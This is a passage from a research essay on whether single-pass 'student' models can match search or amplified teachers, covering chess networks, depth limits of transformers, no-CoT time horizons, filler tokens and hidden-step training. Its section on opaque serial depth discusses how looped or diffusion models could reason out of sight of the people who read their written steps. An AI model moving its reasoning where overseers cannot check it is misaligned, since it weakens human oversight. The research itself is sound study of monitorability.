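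The choice of opponents affects the rating even more. The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against bots on the same site. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions, so the student doesn't have to convert its advantage into a win, that people and bots seldom play each other, so their ratings aren't comparable, and that bots are better at punishing an occasional tactical blunder. The gap of about 600 points between these two ratings is larger than the gap between the student and its teacher.

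The student looks much closer on puzzles. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%), although its rating was 171 points lower. The teacher, Stockfish, solved 99.8%, so the student failed 23 times as often.

Larger students did better, but with diminishing returns. A model with 9 million parameters rated 2,025, one with 136 million rated 2,259, and the largest rated 2,299. The last doubling added 40 points, not much more than the margin of error. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in small models at a fixed parameter count, puzzle accuracy peaked at 16 layers and was slightly lower at 32. They could not say whether further scaling would close the gap to Stockfish or doing so would take a new idea.

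These results are all for ordinary chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the same 270-million-parameter model drops closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game starts. The pieces move by nearly the same rules, so search should still work, and the gap is probably wider in Chess960 than in the table.

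### Searchless chess since 2025

In early 2025, search still had the advantage. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which tried to train a network to look ahead by itself, acknowledged that looking even one move ahead with a value network beat playing the move a policy network rated highest.

The strongest searchless player since then is a version of Leela's network that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues built in *Chessformer* (2026). It represents the board as 64 separate squares and learns how they relate in each position. They trained it on games that an earlier Leela had played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move, and it learned to predict how much of the search went to each possible move. With 191 million parameters and a single forward pass, it reached a rating of 2,374. An older convolutional Leela network of about the same size, used in the same way, reached 2,096.

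The new network also needed far less computation than the 270-million-parameter transformer it beat, using 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move instead of 427 billion. When Monroe and colleagues had it evaluate the position after every legal move, which took about 20 times the computation of a single pass, its rating rose to 2,466.

A single pass of the new network still can't match a search. It is rated 484 points below the 2,858 that an older version of Leela reached with 400 simulations. The two ratings are roughly comparable because Monroe and colleagues set their scale so that the transformer had the rating Ruoss and colleagues had given it.

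Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, suggest two reasons why copying a search is a poor way to learn to play without one:

- The search's favourite move may be the wrong move for a player that can't search. A sharp sacrifice, for example, may win only if the follow-up is exact. A player who is likely to miss the follow-up would do better with something quieter.
- The training positions come from games played with search. A weaker player gets into different positions, including bad ones of its own making, and has had less practice at them.

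To correct both, they trained Monroe's released network further by having it play itself without search, rewarding it for winning. To stop it from settling on a single line of play, they penalised it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. After 2,000 training steps, the best version was rated 16.6 points higher than the original, give or take 8.3. Miłosz and colleagues caution that this was the best of many settings, so luck accounts for part of the gain. The run was short and a longer one might do better, but this one recovered only a few percent of the 484 points.

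They also trained one network only to solve puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Puzzle accuracy would therefore have misled a developer trying to judge how well the student had caught up with its teacher.

The network's weakness shows most clearly in forced checkmates. Miłosz and colleagues counted a mate as solved only if the network's favourite move kept the mate alive at every turn:

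| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the original network | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The drop comes mostly from individual moves getting harder to find as the mate gets further away. Longer mates also allow more chances to go wrong, but that accounts for only a small part. If the network found each move in a mate in five as reliably as in a mate in two, about 99.4% of the time, it would solve 97% of them.

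When the network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a smaller Leela network often worked out a winning move in its middle layers and then preferred a safer move in its last ones. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), on a related Leela network, similarly states in its subtitle that learned priors override look-ahead. So some of the gap may come from how the network uses a calculation it has already made, and better training could in principle close that part of the gap without more layers.

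The strongest claims about these networks go beyond the evidence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network beat a human player rated above 2,100 by five games to none. Miłosz and colleagues prefer the word "master", because the only other evidence from games against people comes from fast online chess. None of these networks has played at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments.

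### Whether training closes the gap

A fast player can catch up with a slow player that has stopped improving. Monroe's network rates 2,466 when it evaluates every legal move, about level with the 2,470 that AlphaZero reached with a 400-simulation search. The ratings come from two tournaments that shared only one reference player, so a difference of 50 points either way wouldn't be surprising. Jones's exchange rate describes the same process in Hex, where enough extra training replaces any given amount of search.

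But the slow player improves too, because its search uses the same network. In Ruoss's tournament, Leela's network was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's without search and 388 points stronger with 400 simulations, so the gap between fast and slow play fell from 693 points for AlphaZero to 566 for Leela. Similarly, Monroe's network without search was 278 points stronger than the older convolutional network. When Monroe and colleagues put both into the full Leela engine, the new network made the engine over 100 points stronger at each of three time limits. The resulting engine later won several computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

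In both cases, better networks helped the fast player more than the slow one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. I would not read much into the exact amounts, since an extra point may be harder to win near the top of the scale, and the full Leela engine played different opponents from the network alone.

The gap can disappear when the slow system can no longer improve. That happens on a small Hex board, where the best agents already play perfectly, and it could happen with the permutation tables, where no system can score above 100%. Chess and Go have not reached that point. The comparison of two transit designs presumably hasn't either, because a person with more assistants could always examine another consideration.

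The training loop can work even if the gap never closes. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and became the strongest Go program of its time, although its network alone was far weaker than the full program in the final tournament. The gap matters when somebody wants to use the network by itself. In Go and chess, the network alone would play about as well as a slow system from some years earlier, and developers still use search when they want the strongest play.

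## How many dependent steps fit in one forward pass

More training has made fast chess and Go models stronger, but they still don't match models that search. This may be because a forward pass has too few layers for all the steps that must happen one after another, a limit that would apply to any student that answers directly. If so, the size of the gap depends on the task, and for some tasks no amount of training will close it.

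### The serial depth of a tree of calls

The tenth model in the transit example imitates the work of 29,524 people, arranged in ten levels, with three assistants for everyone above the bottom level. With unlimited staff, the time this team needs depends on whether the assistants can work simultaneously. Count one step for each person's answer, and ignore the time spent writing subquestions. If everyone asks b subquestions and there are d levels of people, the serial depth is

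- d, if the subquestions run in parallel
- 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹ = (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1), if each subquestion has to wait for the answer to the one before

Working in parallel, the team finishes in ten steps. If each subquestion has to wait for the one before it, only one person works at a time, and the serial depth is 29,524, the number of people. Most real trees would fall in between. Two assistants can estimate the construction costs of the two transit designs at the same time, but a question about how to pay for the cheaper one has to wait for both.

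Amplification allows steps to run in sequence. In the 2018 method, H asks subquestions one at a time. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage over human organisations, because many tasks may be hard to do in parallel and each copy of the model can start after the previous one has finished. A student with a fixed number of layers is weakest on those hard-to-parallelise tasks.

The tree's serial depth is an upper limit on the number of dependent steps a task needs, and a student may find a shorter way. In the wildcard task, a pattern with six stars takes six levels of splitting to reach its 64 function values. But the answer is the sum of those values, and a single attention layer can combine many values at once.

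### The argument for an unavoidable gap

The case that some gaps can't be closed goes like this:

1. A network that answers in one pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of dependent steps, however large the question is.
2. For some tasks, the number of dependent steps grows with the size of the question, and no procedure of practical size avoids this.
3. An amplified system can do some of these tasks, because it can make more calls when the question is larger.
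4. So on these tasks, no student with a fixed number of layers can match the amplified system at every size.

The first premise describes how these networks are built, and the third holds wherever H can split the question. Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because it doesn't specify the size at which the student starts to fail.

### What theorists have proved

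Complexity theorists study dependent steps using *circuits*, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows only polynomially. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. They can do some quite complicated arithmetic, such as multiplying two long numbers or adding up a long list of them.

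Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that every number in the network has on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens, and that the feedforward parts need only modest memory. Real networks use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is stricter once inputs are long enough. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, then such transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size or always tell whether a given grammar generates a given sentence. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits.

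More precise arithmetic doesn't seem to help. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical. Less precision tightens the bound. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the number of bits is fixed and the network rounds after every addition, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without threshold gates. Such a network can't tell whether a long enough string contains an even number of ones, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

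Merrill and Sabharwal list three limits of their theorem. It applies to large inputs, so a transformer might still handle the same problem easily when the input is small. It concerns exact answers, although related results sometimes rule out good approximations too. It also doesn't cover a transformer that reads back its own output.

A transformer can carry out more dependent steps if it reads back its own output. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, and the next pass reads it, so the computation can get deeper for as long as the model keeps writing. A very short chain of thought adds no computing power, however, because a shallow circuit could check every possible text in parallel. Ten tokens that are each a 0 or a 1, for example,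 allow only 1,024 texts. The same is true of any chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly reports that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little power, while a number proportional to the length of the input adds much more. It also cites a result from the same year that transformers can solve a modular arithmetic problem with written steps but probably cannot without them.

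Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Transformers that answered without writing out steps were mostly about 20% accurate, the same as guessing among five answers. Those that wrote out the partial results did well once they had more than a few layers.

In principle, a single call with a long enough chain of thought can match any tree of calls. The theorem allows one written token for each elementary operation in the tree, which would make the text very long. However, a wide network can do much work in parallel between tokens.

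### Sixty-three lookups in nine layers

The permutation task from 2018 shows how many sequential steps a shallow network can save by reordering the work. Its questions need up to 63 lookups in a row, but the student has only nine layers: six encoder layers for the table and three decoder layers for the question.

Suppose that each encoder layer can do one round of lookups for all 64 entries of the table at the same time. The entry for x starts out holding σ(x). To find where eight steps lead, once every entry holds its four-step result, the entry for x reads its own σ⁴(x), say 17, goes to the entry for 17, and copies σ⁴(17), which is σ⁸(x). Six layers can build the following powers of σ:

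| Encoder layer | New powers | Made by combining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 + 2, 2 + 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 + 4 |
| 4 | 12 and 16 | 4 + 8, 8 + 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 + 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 16 + 32 |

Layers 2 and 4 each do two combinations in parallel. Each entry then holds nine powers: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 48.

The three decoder layers use these powers as base-4 digits. Any number of lookups k up to 63 can be written as a + b + c, with a from {0, 1, 2, 3}, b from {0, 4, 8, 12} and c from {0, 16, 32, 48}, and each layer handles one term. To go 63 steps, the decoder looks up the third power, then the twelfth, then the forty-eighth.

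This idealised count assumes that attention performs perfect lookups, and it shows only that nine layers could be enough. Christiano and colleagues did not work out what the trained network learned.

With this method, each encoder layer can at most double the highest available power, so six layers reach at most the 64th power, and three decoder lookups cover at most 192 steps. The amplified system could handle a thousand steps by halving a few more times. The student would need at least three more encoder layers to get that far by the same method. The required depth grows only with the logarithm of k, but a fixed number of layers still limits how large k can be.

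### Chains that cannot be regrouped

Doubling works because the lookups can be grouped in any way and a table for two steps is no bigger than a table for one. The network can therefore combine the second half of the lookups before it has computed the result of the first half.

Some chains of assignments can also be evaluated by combining steps in pairs. Suppose each variable takes one of eight values, f is a known function, and the definitions run x₁ := f(x₀, 3), x₂ := f(x₁, 7), and so on. Each line maps the previous value to a new one, so a table with eight entries describes it completely. Two consecutive tables combine into another eight-entry table, so six rounds of pairing reduce 64 lines to one table.

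The trick fails when lines can use any earlier variables, as in x₉ := f(x₂, x₈) followed by x₁₀ := f(x₉, x₅). To summarise a stretch of the program in advance, the network would need an entry for every combination of the earlier values that the stretch uses. With ten such variables, that is 8¹⁰ entries, about a billion. No known method handles every such program in few rounds with a network of reasonable size. Because f can act as a logic gate, this form of the problem includes computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, which Li and colleagues list among the tasks conjectured to be inherently serial. When they trained transformers on that task, written steps helped greatly, especially for networks with few layers.

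A student can therefore match the amplified system on one task but not on another, even when the two trees have the same number of calls and the same serial depth. The tasks differ in how much information each stretch of the computation passes to the next.

### Shortcuts that training finds

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case that shallow networks can do more than they seem able to. It studies *finite automata*, machines that read symbols one at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. For example, a machine that checks whether it has seen an even number of ones has two states. A network that copied such a machine step by step would need a layer for every symbol.

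They proved that much shallower networks always exist. A transformer can reproduce the machine's behaviour over T symbols with a depth on the order of log T, by combining tables in pairs as above. For a large family of machines, which they call solvable, the depth doesn't need to grow with T, although the network may have to be enormously wide if the machine has many states. For the remaining machines, which include one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, no such fixed-depth network exists unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it.

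Training can find these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 100-symbol sequences from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best network reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, even for the five-object rearrangements on which Li and colleagues' networks mostly guessed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Liu and colleagues report the best of 20 training runs and describe training as highly unstable. A shallow solution may exist that most runs miss.

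The shortcuts were also brittle. Networks that had learned to tell whether a string had an even or odd number of ones, from training strings that were about half ones, became less accurate as that proportion changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that these networks count the ones and then decide whether the total is even, and so fail on totals that were rare in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings. An older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time kept perfect accuracy in both tests, and so did a transformer trained to write out its steps and attend mainly to recent ones. Each round of amplification brings larger questions, so a student that learned a shortcut on smaller questions may fail on the new ones unless the developers retrain it on them.

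Even when a shallow solution exists, it can be very hard to learn. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for parity, the same even-or-odd problem, in a simplified transformer with one attention layer. With written steps, the network combines two bits at a time, so each target depends jointly on only two inputs. If it has to skip one level of steps, it must learn a target that depends jointly on four. The paper derives that the number of training examples needed grows like m² in the first case and m⁶ in the second, where m is the context length. At 20 tokens, skipping the level takes 160,000 times as many examples, ignoring constant factors.

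Their theorem covers one task and one small architecture, and a deeper network might learn the intermediate results in its own layers. Still, the theorem gives a reason to expect gaps in tasks where a shallow solution exists. It also fits the experience of Christiano and colleagues, whose networks needed tens of millions of examples even with correct answers.

### Stored knowledge and typical questions

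A student doesn't have to compute during a forward pass what it learned in training. If every question used the same permutation, the student could memorise the result of twenty steps for each of the 64 numbers and answer with one lookup. Christiano and colleagues instead drew a new permutation each time, and there are about 10⁸⁹ permutations of 64 numbers, so the student could not memorise them.

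A shallow circuit can replace a computation of any depth if it stores enough answers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a table listing the right output for every possible input is a shallow circuit of exponential size. The second premise is therefore limited to procedures of practical size.

Real questions usually require both knowledge and reasoning. A student could know from training what dozens of past rail projects cost, but it can't know how a design drawn last week differs from them. The depth limit applies mainly to the new part of the question, and it is hard to predict how many dependent steps that part needs.

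The theorems also concern the hardest questions of each size, while a student may be given mostly easy ones. In the shortest-path task from 2018, for example, a system that can find the distance between two points can also tell whether any route connects them. Under standard conjectures, transformers can't do even that at every size, with or without a logarithmic number of written steps. The 2018 student still learned the task. Its graphs had 64 randomly linked points, and a typical route in such a graph is only about five links long. If the points formed a single line, the longest route would have 63 links.

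The assignment task was similarly mild. Eight of its 64 variables began as plain numbers, and each of the others depended on two earlier variables picked at random. One chain could in the worst case run through all 56 computed variables, but by a rough calculation the average chain behind a variable was between three and four steps long. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how a student would do on long chains.

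Experiments would have to determine whether questions like the transit comparison are closer to the random graph or to the line. If H uses amplification mainly to gather many separate considerations, the student needs width and knowledge more than depth. Long plans and proofs are harder for the student because late steps depend on results from much earlier.

### Adding depth by looping

The argument also doesn't apply to a student whose depth isn't fixed, such as a model that repeats some of its layers. If one layer could evaluate one assignment, Geiping and colleagues' model, which has an effective depth of 132 layers, could follow a chain of about 130 assignments that can't be regrouped. If its eight distinct layers ran only once each, it could follow only eight.

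Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this extra depth with *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a system can do between two points that people can read, such as written tokens. They measure length in elementary operations. Multiplying two numbers takes one step, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added in parallel. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound is 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

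These figures count additions and multiplications, so a depth of 11,662 does not mean that Gemma can do 11,662 steps of reasoning. They are more useful for comparing designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, and S is the number of tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and d = 4,096 has a depth of about 4,500 on a thousand-token question and about 5,100 on a million-token one. The depth grows by about 13% when the question is a thousand times longer, so it is nearly fixed, as in the first premise.

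The measure grows very differently in other designs. In the table, T is the number of tokens, D is the same as d above, and C is the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network that carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that feeds its last hidden state back in C times | C × L × (log T + log D) |
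| Transformer that runs all its layers k times per token | k × the depth of one pass |

Ordinary training doesn't move a model from one row to another. Sheffield and colleagues note that training a model to fold several written steps into one pass leaves its depth unchanged. The same is true of distillation, so a student of an amplified system has to find a shorter procedure than its teacher's. Sheffield and colleagues do think a shallow model might learn some skills from a deep teacher that it would not learn alone.

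Looping increases a model's depth, but a fixed number of loops still limits how many dependent steps it can take. Thirty-two loops raise that limit by a factor of at most 32, and a large enough question will still exceed it. The student avoids the limit only if the number of loops can grow with the question, and then it also takes longer to answer.

Among open-source models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They also found that depth has grown little in recent years, apart from a few unusual designs. Closed models are harder to judge. Some reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a looped model. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

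Larger increases are possible. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole block of text over several passes and carries internal numbers from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary Gemma model if people can't read those numbers, and at only 1.1 times if they can.

The researchers who developed the opaque depth measure want to keep it low, because a model that can't reason far in one pass has to write down its longer reasoning, where people can check it. In Christiano's amplification scheme, a looped student could match a deeper tree of calls, but the overseer would have less to read when checking how the student reached its answer.

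## How much models can reason without writing the steps down

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured how hard a question today's models can answer directly, which a developer can't work out from a bound on depth. Their paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought), tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. Prompts and limits on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half the questions that take a person about three minutes.

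### Three minutes of human work

To turn scores into minutes, Ward and colleagues needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with such times. For others they ran small trials with people, and for the rest they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the time after it had seen examples of real human times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. In one common form it is

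P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human solve time, β sets how quickly success falls off on longer questions, and h is the *time horizon*, the solve time at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a three-minute horizon still misses some shorter questions. If β were 1, it would get about 86% of 30-second questions right and about 9% of half-hour ones.

Claude's time estimates are the weakest part of this evidence, but the horizon grew at roughly the same rate when Ward and colleagues kept only the questions with measured human times. They also built a second scale that uses no human times and instead rates each question by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it in eight attempts. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens.

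The time horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The token horizon has doubled every 437 days. An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time about half as long, 182 days, for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then came from written reasoning. If both rates held, the ratio between the two horizons would double about once a year, so a student that answers directly would fall further behind a teacher that writes out its reasoning. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks.

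The same figures give a rough idea of how much a student must improve to match one round of amplification. Suppose H works for three minutes and calls three copies of a model that each do three minutes' worth of work, for a total of twelve minutes. To match that, the student's horizon would have to double twice, which takes about two years of ordinary progress at the measured rate. Minutes don't really add up like this, because separate considerations fit into one pass more easily than steps that build on each other.

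Ward and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, since reasoning models rarely have to answer at once and better prompting might improve their results. But the estimate may also be too high, because some of the questions test recall, and a model may remember something that a person would need three minutes to work out. Extending the trend gives about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, but the interval is so wide that this projection could easily be off by years.

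### Facts that a model knows but cannot combine

Models do much worse than the average horizon would suggest when the answer depends on several facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Answering this takes two facts, or *hops*: who directed the film, and when that person was born. For each model, the paper kept only the questions whose separate facts the model got right when asked one at a time, so an amplified system that asked for one fact per call would get nearly all of them right.

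When DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered without writing down steps, they got only 37% to 64% of the two-fact questions right. None got more than 12% right on questions with four or more facts.

Models do better when the prompt contains the facts. Detkov and colleagues replaced every name with an invented one, so that memory was no help, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains of facts. All three models then got every two-fact question right and at least 94% of the three-fact ones. Accuracy fell on longer chains. Kimi scored 81% with four facts, 58% with five and 29% with six, and the other two did no better than guessing with six. Models did best on six-fact chains, at 36% to 71%, when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that they could use memory too.

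A distilled student model that learned every company director's name in training might still fail a question that requires combining two of those facts, unless the prompt stated them.

Some two-step questions are hard even when the prompt contains all the facts needed. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of links among 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two links from a given start. The models could name a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. The other 12 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern. This is probably because the links branch. In a chain of facts each name leads to one other name, but here each point has about three links, and the model has to follow them all and rule out the points that are also direct neighbours.

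A much smaller model may fail on even the simplest chain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models seven short sentences after general-purpose pretraining: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, reaching about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

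According to the review in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answering a two-step question often retrieves the intermediate fact (the director's name, say) but doesn't use it in its later layers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers by copying hidden states from late layers back into earlier ones. This suggests that the model may retrieve the name too late, after the layers that could have looked up the director's birth year have already run.

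In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that looping a model, so that it runs its layers again, wasn't enough on its own to get round this. They wrote two-hop questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example, and an ordinary transformer and a looped one both answered almost none of them. They then designed three looped models that pass the intermediate entity to the second loop as an ordinary input word. Two of the three answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When they were trained on every token of the text, as language models normally are, accuracy rose and then declined. An amplification student trains on answers, which worked better here, but it would normally start from a model trained on every token.

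### Filler tokens

Putting meaningless text, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer can help a model that answers directly, because the model can use the extra positions for computation. If the developer supplies the filler, the model can process all of it at the same time as the question, so the filler adds little delay. It adds room for parallel work but no layers, so it can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps as written reasoning does.

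Earlier models gained nothing from this without special training. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Ward's study, found that recent ones do. As Brauer and colleagues report, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two open models:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
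|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Find a letter in a name that takes two lookups | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

The "two recalled facts" questions are sums such as "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon". Both models gained less on them than on the equations, which appear in full in the prompt. When a model got such a sum wrong, its hidden states usually contained both numbers but not their total, so it had usually recalled the facts but failed to add them.

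Filler helps some models little or not at all on some tasks. In the same study, a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the gain for another large Qwen model depended on the kind of filler, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the task. On four-digit multiplication with ten examples, the model scored 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers as filler added 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colours cut the score to almost zero. No filler helped on a multi-step arithmetic task where the model scored near zero without it. Filler seems to make a model more reliable at tasks it can nearly do already.

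Smaller models also improve. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice benchmarks, though a 14-billion-parameter model gained far less than the others.

### Deleting the written steps

So far the models have had no training in doing without written steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, devised a method that starts from a model that writes its reasoning and removes the text a little at a time:

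1. Train the model on worked solutions, so that it writes all the reasoning tokens z₁ to zₘ and then the answer y.
2. Delete the first reasoning token from every training example and continue training. The model now has to produce the rest without having written that token.
3. Keep deleting from the front, eight tokens for each pass through the training data in the main experiments.
4. When no reasoning is left, continue training on questions and answers alone.

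At training step t the model minimises

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁ … zₘ | x), with s = ⌊Δt/T⌋

where x is the question, Δ is the number of tokens deleted per pass through the data, and T is the number of training steps in a pass. Once s exceeds m, only the answer remains.

For 12 × 34, the full solution is 8 4 + 0 6 3, followed by the answer 8 0 4. Each number is written backwards because multiplication starts from the last digit, so this means 48 + 360 = 408. After one deletion the solution begins at 4, and after six the model must go straight from the question to 8 0 4.

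Training is delicate because each deletion changes the target abruptly. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser's running averages after every deletion. In about 2% of cases they also deleted a few tokens ahead of schedule to prepare the model for the next stage. When either measure was left out, accuracy collapsed and didn't recover. Training also failed when they deleted sixteen tokens per pass, and in one of two runs that differed only in their random seed.

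GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, got 29% of four-digit by four-digit multiplications right when trained on answers alone, and almost none of the larger ones. After training that deleted the written steps in stages, it got 99% of nine-digit by nine-digit multiplications right. With the steps written out it got 100%, but took 11 times as long. The written solution to a nine-digit problem has 246 tokens, so deleting eight per pass took about 31 passes through 808,000 examples, or about 25 million examples counting repeats.

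At eleven digits, the method couldn't remove all the steps. A partly trained model that still wrote some of them got over 70% of the answers right and ran four times as fast as full written reasoning.

These products take more than one forward pass. The answer to a nine-digit problem has up to 18 digits, and the model writes them from last to first, using one pass for each. Every pass can read the digits already written, which helps with carrying. The model has no scratch space, but it has more depth than a student that answers in a single token.

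Deng and colleagues had less success with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained on answers alone, 51% after staged deletion, and 68% when it wrote out its reasoning. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, improved only from 28% to 31% with staged deletion, against 74% with written steps. In a later test by other researchers, a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters scored 19.0% after staged deletion, below the 30.9% it reached when trained on answers alone. The written solutions to these problems are short, about 20 tokens, but they vary more than the steps of long multiplication, which follow the same procedure every time.

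An earlier paper from the same group, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a separate network to predict the hidden states of a teacher that wrote out its steps. The method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit multiplication.

### Replacing text with hidden steps

Other methods drop the words but keep some extra sequential computation. In Coconut, Hao and colleagues fed hidden states back into the model. Like Deng's method, Coconut removes the written steps in stages, but it replaces each one with one or two hidden steps. With six hidden steps, the model makes seven sequential passes through its layers before it answers.

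On GSM8K, GPT-2 scored 16.5% with no reasoning steps, 34.1% with Coconut, which uses hidden steps, and 42.9% with written steps. When Hao and colleagues ran the staged training without the hidden steps, the model scored 21.6%. When they replaced each hidden step with a fixed placeholder token, it scored 24.1%. The extra depth from the hidden steps therefore accounts for at least ten points of Coconut's score.

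Results were quite different on ProsQA, a puzzle in which the model follows links between invented categories. Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. But a model that went through the staged training with no hidden steps got 95.5%, and Deng's method got 98.2%. So a direct answer is enough on this task, and the trained student is both faster and more accurate than a model that reasons in text. The model that writes its reasoning tends to commit to a wrong path early and then invent a link to escape from it.

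Hao and colleagues found that the model needed staged training. When they trained it with hidden steps from the start, using only questions and answers, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than a model without hidden steps. The basic amplification student also trains only on questions and answers, but developers could save the amplified system's intermediate answers and use them for staged training.

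Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one model plays both parts. As teacher, it reads a written solution and predicts the answer. As student, it takes six hidden steps and predicts the same answer. At the token just before the answer, an extra loss pulls the student's hidden states h towards the teacher's, averaged over the M layers:

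L = (1/M) Σₗ |h_teacher,ₗ − h_student,ₗ|

Training holds the teacher's hidden states fixed and changes only the student's. The idea is that the teacher's states at this token already reflect the whole solution, and the student can learn to reach the same states in fewer steps.

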